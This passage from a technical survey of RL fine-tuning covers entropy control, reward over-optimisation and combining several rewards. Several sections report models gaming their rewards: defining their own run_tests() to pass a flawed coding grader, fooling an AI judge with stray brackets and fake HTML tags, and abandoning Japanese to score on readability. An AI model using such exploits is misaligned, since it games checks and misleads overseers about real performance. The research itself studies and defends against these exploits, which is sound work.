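Jin and colleagues found that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the collapse in entropy. When they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, entropy ended at 0.015, compared with 0.884 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. They also tried ignoring a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages, which gave a mathematics accuracy of 44.9%, compared with 45.0% for Clip-Cov, though entropy was lower (0.058 against 0.209). Selecting tokens by covariance may matter less for accuracy than the theory suggests.

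### Separate strengths for successes and failures

Since some entropy comes from good answers and some from bad ones, a control can treat the two differently. AsymGRPO, the method that Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, propose, uses one strength for successes and another for failures. If a share $p$ of a group's answers pass, the advantages are

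$$A_{\text{pass}} = \Big(\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)^{\beta_{\text{pos}}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{\beta_{\text{neg}}}$$

Ordinary GRPO sets both exponents to 0.5. If one answer in eight passes, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With both exponents at zero, a passing answer gets 1 and a failure gets −1, regardless of difficulty.

Gu and colleagues started with both exponents at zero and raised one at a time. Raising $\beta_{\text{pos}}$ to 0.5 increased entropy and accuracy, and left fewer prompts with no correct answer. Raising $\beta_{\text{neg}}$ to 0.5 lowered entropy, but accuracy still improved. A uniform entropy bonus raised entropy but gave lower accuracy than raising $\beta_{\text{pos}}$, and barely changed the number of prompts with no correct answer.

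They call the first kind of entropy "productive" and the second "noisy". They chose these labels after seeing which changes improved accuracy, so a developer cannot use them to decide in advance which entropy to keep. Raising $\beta_{\text{pos}}$ also gives the most weight to rare successes on hard prompts, which is desirable only if the checker is right about them.

Jin and colleagues multiply the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. They lower $\lambda$ by 0.05 when entropy is below a target of 0.2 and raise it by 0.05 when entropy is above the target. This kept entropy close to the target and gave the best average mathematics accuracy of any method they tested (45.7%).

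### Setting the strength

Whichever control a developer chooses, the published runs suggest a few practical steps.

1. **Fix the rounding first.** Compute the probability ratios in full precision. Otherwise the control may be compensating for a software problem.
2. **Measure the starting entropy.** Jin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from the training set.
3. **Choose a target, and expect to revise it.** With the adjustable bonus, a floor of 0.37 gave 45.4% accuracy in mathematics and a floor of 0.2 gave 43.1%. AEnt worked with a band of 0.15 to 0.24 for one model and 0.35 to 0.62 for another. Cui and colleagues say that the best level is an open question.
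4. **Let entropy fall while the reward is rising.** *Long-MDR* (2026), which describes training a research agent, diagnoses collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. The developers then go back to the last checkpoint before the collapse, and resume with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate.
5. **Watch answer length and format.** One of the Clip-Cov runs by Yu and colleagues solved 60.8% of MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Answers had grown to the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer had fallen from 95.2% to 1.0%. With nearly every answer failing, there was almost no reward signal left for a recovery.

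Clip-Cov can also work well over a long run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training an agent, used the same settings as Cui and colleagues and describes entropy settling into a band that drifted slowly from 0.73 to 0.64. This decline improved accuracy on simple questions.

### Checking the cost to capability

The largest reported gain was for Qwen2.5-32B, which Cui and colleagues tested on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table shows three of the scores and the average over all seven.

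| Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 | 45.8 |
| Higher upper clip | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov raised the AIME 2024 score by 15 percentage points, or about 4.5 of the 30 problems. Raising the upper clipping threshold improved that score nearly as much, but it lowered the MATH500 score by 7 points, and performance declined later in training. KL-Cov improved the average score without that drop.

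The benefit is much less certain for smaller models. On Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues report averages of 38.6% for GRPO and 40.6% for KL-Cov. Hu and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems, with a shorter length limit, and GRPO did better, averaging 41.2% against 39.3% for both Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The two teams used different sets of benchmarks, so their averages are not directly comparable, but the results still conflict on which method is better.

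Jin and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, of about 20 training variants on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained only on mathematics but also tested coding and instruction-following. The scores are percent accuracy, averaged over 64 attempts.

| Method | Final entropy | Mathematics | Coding | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 12.4 | 29.8 |
| Higher upper clip | 0.539 | 44.0 | 5.9 | 31.4 |
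| Adjustable bonus, floor 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 6.3 | 29.7 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 7.9 | 31.1 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 7.6 | 30.8 |
| Reweighted positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7 | 6.9 | 31.9 |
| Only zero or negative advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 3.6 | 33.7 |

No entropy control improved the mathematics score by even one point over GRPO, and several lowered it. Coding scores fell more, with every control in the table scoring at least a third lower than GRPO. Most controls slightly improved instruction-following. A developer who checked only mathematics would miss both changes.

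Higher entropy also helped keep the model's confidence informative in these experiments. GRPO made the model more confident in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap in confidence between the two, so its confidence became a weaker indicator of whether an answer was right. A small positive entropy bonus reduced this problem, and a negative bonus made it worse.

Each AEnt step took only 7% to 9% more GPU time than a GRPO step. In the first experiment, AEnt matched GRPO's best score after 35 GPU-hours, compared with 57 for GRPO, but took 69 to reach its own best score.

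Entropy control may be most useful when a model will need more training later. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on either competition mathematics or AppWorld, a set of tasks that require using software tools, and then switched it to the other. Models first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those trained with DAPO or REPO kept exploring and did better. However, the team's best AppWorld result came from a larger model trained with RLOO, without explicit entropy control. RLOO makes one update per batch, so the model always learns from fresh answers. This model completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones.

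## Experiments on whether entropy reduces reward hacking

To test whether entropy reduces reward hacking, researchers need a proxy that can go wrong and a separate measure of the true objective.

### The over-optimisation curve and early stopping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built a test of this kind from reward models alone. They treated one model's scores as the truth and used this *gold* reward model to label pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models on those labels, then trained policies on a proxy's scores while recording the gold scores. A gold model lets researchers measure the true objective as often as they want at little expense, but it can't show whether people would like the answers.

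The gain in gold reward followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The fitted constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the sizes of the proxy reward model and its training set. The gain peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$ and falls to zero where $\log d = a/b$, so for any constants the policy has lost its whole gain when its KL divergence reaches $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the value at the peak. The peak is broad. A policy that stops at half the ideal KL divergence gets 95% of the maximum gain, and one that goes to twice the ideal gets 92%.

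When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of a KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, so its effect resembled early stopping. The penalty also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, and the team set it to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments. Early stopping is therefore a sensible baseline for any restraint, including an entropy bonus.

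The curve has held up better than the finding about the penalty. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the curve also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It predicted AI-judged win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not eliminate over-optimisation.

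Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that the route a policy takes during training matters, as well as how far it ends up from the starting policy. They used *reference resets*, which make the current policy the new reference at regular intervals, usually every 200 steps. In theory, repeated resets are equivalent to a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference. The two approaches reached similar proxy rewards, but resets gave a much higher gold reward.

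On Reddit summaries, resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B, a small language model, from 62.2% to 78.1%, as scored by the gold model. Two other models gained 8 and 16 percentage points, and a fourth stayed at about 82%. On Pythia 1B, resets outperformed every fixed penalty strength tested, as well as a penalty that weakened on a schedule. A penalty can therefore do better than early stopping if its anchor moves, although resets need many more training steps.

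### A direct test of the entropy bonus

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether RLHF still works when an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. They had some reason to expect it would, because SimPO, a method that learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, performs well without a reference policy. They showed that SimPO's objective follows from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning if the entropy coefficient is inversely proportional to the length of the answer and a fixed margin separates good answers from bad ones.

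In ordinary RLHF, the policy writes new answers throughout training. The equivalent training reward is

$$r(x,y) - \frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The second term roughly pays for entropy per token, so a longer answer does not automatically earn a larger bonus.

The experiments used Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, trained with the RLOO algorithm to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o-mini compared their summaries with human-written ones. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where KL-penalised training works well, the 1B model over-optimised with every entropy coefficient tested.

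Training went better at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$. In well-behaved runs, the model won 50% to 55% of comparisons, up from 30% to 35% before reinforcement learning. But it also won about 50% with an entropy coefficient of zero, so the lower learning rate probably accounts for most of the improvement. Smaller steps keep the policy closer to its starting point, much as early stopping does.

No run of the larger, 2.8B model beat the starting model, even at the low learning rates of $10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-8}$. With a KL penalty, the same model did well over the same number of steps at $10^{-6}$, a rate 10 to 20 times higher.

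The entropy bonus declined and then stayed stable in the successful runs, but in the over-optimised runs it rose while the summaries got worse. The rise could be due to the bonus pushing the policies towards random text or to the early spread of a rare exploit.

Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy makes reward hacking worse. The correlation is weak support for this, because a policy that drifts into incoherent text will have high entropy whatever caused the drift. In a more informative test, they penalised entropy instead of rewarding it. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where every entropy bonus had failed, the penalty prevented over-optimisation in the 1B model and gave competitive results. With the 2.8B model, the penalty was either so strong that learning stalled or so weak that the policy over-optimised.

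The result is probably mixed because an entropy penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy only early in training. The penalty rewards text to which the current policy assigns high probability. At the start of training, the current policy is the reference policy, so the penalty discourages strange text. As the policy changes, different text becomes likely under it, and the penalty ties it less and less to the reference policy.

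The team also looked for a purely technical cause of the over-optimisation. With the entropy bonus, each update changed the policy more as training went on, so they reduced the clipping threshold from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, but the 2.8B model still over-optimised. The 1B and 2.8B policies also ended at almost the same KL divergence from their starting points, but only the 2.8B policy collapsed. The level of divergence that is safe may therefore depend on the model.

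KL penalties can fail too. Of two KL-penalised runs that differed only in the penalty's coefficient, one did well and the other over-optimised. Çağatan and Akgün report that small changes in the coefficient can have large effects, and that it has to be set separately for each model. SimPO was also sensitive to its settings. With Pythia 1B, it over-optimised at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ whatever the margin, but worked well at $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

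These experiments used two small models from one family, a single dataset and an AI judge. They tested a length-normalised bonus with a fixed coefficient, so the results may not apply to methods that adjust the coefficient to hold entropy near a target. An ordinary bonus on the whole answer would probably not have done better, because at the same coefficient it would push a 50-token summary towards random text about 50 times as hard as the normalised bonus does.

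### Two arguments in favour of entropy

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, developed a method that reduced reward hacking, and they interpret the method as a form of entropy regularisation. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The paper defines the *energy* of a list as the sum of its absolute values, and a layer's *energy loss* $\Delta E$ as the energy of its input minus the energy of its output. During ordinary PPO training, energy loss in the final layer gradually rose. It rose most for responses that GPT-4 classified as hacks, such as needlessly repetitive or cautious ones.

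Their method, EPPO, charges the policy for any change in energy loss:

$$r(x,y) - \eta\,\big|\Delta E_{\text{ref}}(x) - \Delta E_{\pi}(x)\big|$$

Here $\Delta E_{\text{ref}}$ comes from the model before reinforcement learning, and $\eta$ sets the strength. On Llama3-8B with general chat prompts, GPT-4 judged EPPO's responses better than plain PPO's 68% of the time and worse 12% of the time. Against PPO with a KL penalty, the figures were 51% and 20%. On one set of prompts with Mistral-7B, the advantage shrank to 36% against 34%. During training, plain PPO improved and then deteriorated. The KL penalty prevented the deterioration, but PPO with the penalty improved less than EPPO.

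The connection to entropy is much weaker than these results. Miao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the entropy of the model's output:

$$H(Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E(X) + c)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is a positive constant and $c$ is the average output energy minus the average input energy. They argue that limiting energy loss keeps this bound from falling, and so keeps entropy from falling too far. But an upper bound only limits how high entropy can go. A policy can have a generous upper bound and still give the same answer every time.

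The definition of $c$ causes a second problem. Since $c$ equals minus the average energy loss, if both averages cover the same prompts, the expectation is the variance of energy loss across prompts. An equal rise in energy loss on every prompt would then leave the bound unchanged. EPPO is easier to understand as a reference penalty that compares the two models' internal activity instead of their output probabilities. Its results are good evidence for anchoring a policy to a trained model, but they provide little evidence about rewarding it for randomness.

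Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that a policy that starts with low entropy hacks its reward faster. They first trained three versions of Qwen3-14B with DPO, which learns from preference pairs and uses a coefficient $\beta$ to keep the policy near its reference. The three versions had $\beta$ set to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on the average score of three small reward models, and used accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as the true objective. Their measure of hacking damage rose with $\beta$, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

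In their explanation, a high $\beta$ lowers entropy, so the policy produces answers that are too similar. The reward models disagree about those answers, and training exploits the disagreement.

The proposition behind the first step contradicts its own proof. The proposition is that entropy never rises as $\beta$ rises, but the proof derives a slope that is never negative, which means that entropy never falls, and presents this as confirmation. The proof also omits the reference policy's log-probabilities from the entropy formula, so its result holds only when the reference policy is uniform.

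With any other reference policy, raising $\beta$ can increase or decrease entropy. Suppose the reference policy writes summary A 90% of the time and summary B 10% of the time. If A scores one point more, raising $\beta$ from 0.455 to a very large value increases the optimal policy's entropy from 0.07 to 0.33. If B scores one point more, the same change reduces it from 0.69 to 0.33. A high $\beta$ returns the policy to the reference in both cases, so the effect on entropy depends on whether the reward had made the policy more or less random than the reference.

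The entropy measurements do not support the explanation. All three versions had an entropy of about 0.81 to 0.82 before the second stage. During that stage, entropy rose by about 0.0025 in the version with the most hacking damage and fell by about 0.004 in the version with the least. These differences are tiny, and the changes during the second stage go against the idea that the most damaged policy would lose the most entropy.

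The damage measure also has problems. It adds up the *Goodhart gap*, the proxy score minus the true score after dividing each by its starting value, but counts only the moments when the gap is positive. The gap was mostly negative, meaning that the scaled proxy score was mostly below the scaled true score. In the low-$\beta$ run the gap reached minus three million, probably because a starting value was close to zero.

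Three results would also fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The runs differed in more than their starting policies, because $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty in the second stage too. *Pessimism's Paradox* is a reasonable warning against assuming that cautious preference training makes later training safe, but it is very weak evidence that low entropy causes hacking.

### Restraints that do not pay for entropy

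Ackermann and colleagues attribute the success of reference resets to the shape of the reward. If similar answers are about equally good, one that the proxy scores far above its neighbours is probably overrated. A judge might score a wrong answer highly because of its odd formatting. A policy exploiting such a narrow peak would lose a lot of reward if its parameters shifted slightly. Resets tended to lead to flatter regions, where the reward model was also more accurate.

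They then targeted flatness directly with *gradient regularisation*, which maximises

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward, and the penalty measures how steeply it changes with the policy's parameters. The program estimates the penalty's effect by calculating the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once a small step away. In one setup, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

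The table compares the method against a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models. The chat scores are win rates according to GPT-4.1 Nano, and the GSM8K scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task and model size | Starting model | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Chat, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Chat, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
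| GSM8K, AI judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, AI judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K, rule-based, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rule-based, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

Hacking was clearest in the runs with an AI judge. Without a restraint, the 1.5B model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In similar runs with the 0.5B model, the policy fooled the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. With rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit, the KL penalty was no better than no restraint.

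The comparison somewhat favours gradient regularisation because it used a higher learning rate in the mathematics experiments, although the team tuned neither penalty's strength. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text consists of discrete tokens. They acknowledge that the method could encourage hacking if the proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region.

Gradient regularisation does not reward randomness. In the example with two summaries, the gradient is $p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$, where $p$ is the probability of A. It is largest when both summaries are equally likely and zero when the policy always writes the same one. Penalising the gradient can therefore favour *low* entropy, yet it restrained hacking in these experiments. The gradient is also close to zero when the policy almost always uses an exploit, so a small gradient does not prove that the policy is behaving well.

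Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured the possible drawbacks of a KL penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose grader had a known flaw. The grader called a function named `run_tests()`, which the model could define itself, so a version that tested nothing earned the same maximum reward as a correct solution.

The team counted a response as hacking if it defined a test that its own solution passed, but the solution was wrong. They trained with a system prompt that described the model as an expert programmer, then tested with that prompt and three others, one of which forbade reward hacking. The table gives average percentages.

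| Method | Accuracy, training prompt | Hacking, training prompt | Accuracy, other prompts | Hacking, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 38.0 | 0.0 | 37.3–43.3 | 0.0 |
| GRPO, no restraint | 45.4 | 49.8 | 43.3–44.0 | 41.8–54.7 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 40.7 | 0.0 | 38.9–42.0 | 0.0 |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2 | 0.2 | 42.7–45.1 | 0.0 |

The KL penalty eliminated the hack, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model on every prompt. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful change. This is plausible, but it is uncertain how much the penalty lowered accuracy relative to unrestrained training. Unrestrained GRPO's accuracy on the training prompt had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, more than its 4.7-point lead over the KL-penalised model. With no system prompt, unrestrained training did not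 improve average accuracy. The comparison also uses only one KL coefficient, 0.05, and a weaker penalty might have kept more of the gain.

Their alternative, *persona-preserving regularisation*, gives the task reward with the programmer prompt but applies the KL penalty without a system prompt, which keeps the policy's answers in that setting close to the original model's. This gives the policy more freedom to change on the training task. The method also nearly eliminated hacking on that task, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to fewer chances for the policy to find the exploit by accident and for training to reinforce it.

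The earlier formula for the optimal policy supports a similar explanation for the ordinary KL penalty. On a problem that the model can't solve, the exploit earned 3 points more than an honest attempt. With $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy would multiply the exploit's relative odds by $e^{3/0.05} = e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$. GRPO rescales rewards, so this figure is rough, but it suggests that the optimal policy would still hack. The trained policy probably didn't hack because it didn't discover the exploit within the 200 updates. A longer run might have ended differently.

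### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of "entropy". Çağatan and Akgün tracked the policy's entropy during training, whereas Sahoo and colleagues emphasised its entropy before reinforcement learning against the reward models. Miao and colleagues proved an upper bound and penalised a different quantity.

Entropy can rise or fall during reward hacking. It rose in the over-optimised Pythia runs, but Stiennon and colleagues' over-trained summariser produced a garbled template, which suggests very low entropy. A change in entropy is therefore a poor test for hacking unless someone also reads the answers.

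The choice of reference explains more. The KL penalty, EPPO and the persona-preserving penalty all compare the policy with a trained model, while an entropy bonus compares it with random text. This is probably why the 2.8B Pythia model did well with a KL penalty and failed with an entropy bonus. Gradient regularisation needs no reference model, but it does use how abruptly the reward changes as a sign of likely errors.

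A KL penalty eliminated hacking of the programming grader but was no better than early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments, probably because the exploits differed in how common they were at the start. The untrained programming model never used the exploit in testing, and a policy that stays close to such a model will seldom try it. A learned reward model's errors, such as slightly overrating long answers, often involve text that the reference policy already produces, so the penalty slows good and bad changes alike.

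None of these experiments varied only the exploit's starting frequency, so its effect is still an inference from different models and tasks. The inference fits the 100-answer example, where the same KL penalty suppressed a rare exploit but not a common one.

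## Combining several rewards into one training signal

A KL penalty does little against an exploit that the reference policy already uses, such as padding a summary. A second reward can help if it falls when the policy exploits the first. To train on several rewards, a developer has to decide what to score separately, put the scores on a common scale, choose a rule for combining them and set the weights. A mistake in any of these steps can let one reward dominate training.

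### Choosing what to score

In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue that each objective can guard against the pursuit of the others. For example, an AI system that maximised only human happiness might keep people in a "gilded cage", which would violate a separate objective of maximising their autonomy. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that scoring objectives separately may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single number.

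Rewards that overlap add little protection and can count for more than the developer intends. Suppose that rewards A and C are independent, and the developer adds a reward B that always agrees with A. If all three have the same variance, their sum is equivalent to 2A + C, which has a correlation of 0.89 with A and 0.45 with C.

Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that adding objectives may make behaviour harder to predict, because the number of ways in which objectives can combine grows exponentially. They add that an agent whose objectives strongly conflict might have an incentive to modify or remove some of them.

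### Putting the scores on a common scale

Rewards come in arbitrary units. A pass/fail check gives 0 or 1, while a learned reward model might give anything from −10 to 10. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 10 and 1, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2+1^2} = 10.05$, so its correlation is $10/10.05 = 0.995$ with the first reward and only 0.0995 with the second. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted rewards have standard deviations of 6 and 0.4, a ratio of 15 to 1 rather than the 3 to 2 that the weights suggest.

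GRPO inherits this problem when developers add the rewards before computing advantages. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that in a large group the correlation between reward $R_i$ and the advantage $A$ is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the total. For independent rewards this reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$, as in the example.

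One experiment used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The model raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. Its English output scored 0.99 for readability.

Their method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

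$$A^{\mathrm{MO}}_g = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_i(o_g) - \mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}$$

Here $o_g$ is one answer in the group and $K$ is the number of rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each one now has the same correlation with the advantage, $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.71 for two rewards. Changing a reward's units no longer affects the advantage. The table gives the Japanese results for Llama, with GPT-4o-mini as a held-out judge.

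| Method | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Correcting the reward worked almost as well as rebalancing it. In a similar Chinese task, 68.7% of Llama's outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, the shares fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, with win rates of 71.5% and 74.0% respectively. A developer who can identify an exploit should therefore penalise it directly, and normalisation is more useful against exploits that nobody has noticed.

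MO-GRPO's equal balancing of rewards can also stop a model from learning. Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on general instructions with two conflicting rewards, one from a reward model that favours long answers and one for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, leaving them at 5.51 and 0.44. They regard this as the right outcome for conflicting objectives, but a developer who wanted the model to improve would be disappointed.

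Normalising within each group also magnifies trivial differences. If eight translations have readability scores between 0.70 and 0.71, that spread of 0.01 has as much influence as a large spread in accuracy. Ichihara and colleagues instead tried estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance from an older dataset and keeping them fixed. This also prevented the exploit, but performed slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising each group, but warn that fixed estimates can make training unstable when the data changes.

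### GDPO and the information lost by adding first

Adding rewards before normalising can hide how much better one answer is than another. Suppose two groups each have two answers, scored on two pass/fail rewards. The answers' totals are 0 and 1 in the first group, and 0 and 2 in the second. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, because it divides each total's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, and both are twice as large in the second group.

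Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same per-reward normalisation as MO-GRPO, with optional weights, and then normalise again over the whole batch of prompts:

$$A_j = \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}, \qquad \hat A_j = \frac{A_j - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the better answer passes both checks and the worse one passes neither, the advantages before the batch step are −1.41 and 1.41, twice those in the group with totals of 0 and 1. The batch step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without this step, and *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains a language model to optimise molecules, also reports that it was important for stability.

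GDPO does not preserve every difference between answers, though. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that score 1, 1, 0 on one check and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1. They expect GDPO to produce non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel. Unequal weights would avoid this. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves more generally that answers with the same weighted total always get the same advantage if developers add the rewards before normalising, and usually get different ones if they normalise each reward first.

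Whether that is an improvement depends on what the weights mean. If a developer chose them to express how much each reward is worth, two answers with the same weighted total should get the same advantage. But GDPO divides each weight by a standard deviation that varies from prompt to prompt, so their advantages can differ. Suppose one answer in 16 passes an accuracy check and half pass a length check. The gap between passing and failing is then about 4.1 for accuracy and 2 for length. With equal weights, accuracy counts about twice as much as length on this prompt, and length counts about twice as much as accuracy on a prompt where the pass rates are reversed.

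This sensitivity to rare successes could also amplify a rare exploit that only one scorer accepts. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that skewed or tied rewards can concentrate most of the advantage on one answer even after GDPO's normalisation. It proposes quantile-based normalisation, which compresses extreme gaps.

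GDPO did better than GRPO in most of Liu and colleagues' tests. On tool-calling tasks, averaged over five runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. GRPO without division by the standard deviation scored 0% on formatting.

In mathematics, the team rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Each cell below gives accuracy on AIME 2024, then the share of answers over that limit.

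| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but every model still lost some accuracy on these hard problems in exchange for shorter answers. In coding, GDPO's advantage in pass rate largely disappeared when the team added a third reward for code that runs without errors. GDPO's code still had fewer errors, though, and fewer of its answers were too long.

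### What a weighted sum optimises

With the scores on a common scale, the developer needs a rule for aggregating them. Suppose a policy can divide 10 units of effort between coverage and accuracy, and each unit adds one point to the score it goes to. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, putting $x$ units into coverage gives

$$0.6x + 0.4(10 - x) = 4 + 0.2x$$

This is highest at $x = 10$, so the best policy puts all 10 units into coverage. Economists call this a *corner solution*. Changing the weights to 0.49 and 0.51 moves all 10 units to accuracy rather than splitting them evenly.

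Applying the original weights to the logarithms of the scores gives $0.6\ln x + 0.4\ln(10-x)$, which is highest at $x = 6$. The policy now puts 6 units into coverage and 4 into accuracy, because each extra point on a score adds less to the total than the one before.

A weighted sum can also give a balanced result if the task itself has diminishing returns. For example, the first few details usually improve a summary's coverage more than the next few do. The returns from an exploit may not diminish. If the reward model rewards length at a constant rate, the tenth padded sentence adds as much reward as the first.

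Some good compromises are out of reach for any weighted sum. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Consider three policies with these scores on two objectives:

- A scores 10 and 0.
- B scores 0 and 10.
- C scores 4 and 4.

Suppose A scores 10 and 0 on two objectives, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 and 4. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If the first objective has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, then A gets $10w$, B gets $10(1-w)$ and C gets 4. No choice of $w$ selects C, because either A or B gets at least 5. The front is *non-convex* because C lies below the straight line from A to B. If C scored 6 and 6 instead, any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. Summing $\ln(1 + \text{score})$ over the two objectives selects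 the original C, which gets 3.22 against 2.40 for A or B.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, use this limitation to argue against weighted sums. They add that suitable weights, even when they exist, can be hard to find because small changes in weights can have large effects on behaviour. In their work on avoiding side effects, single-objective agents sometimes needed much more tuning than multi-objective ones to find a safe policy.

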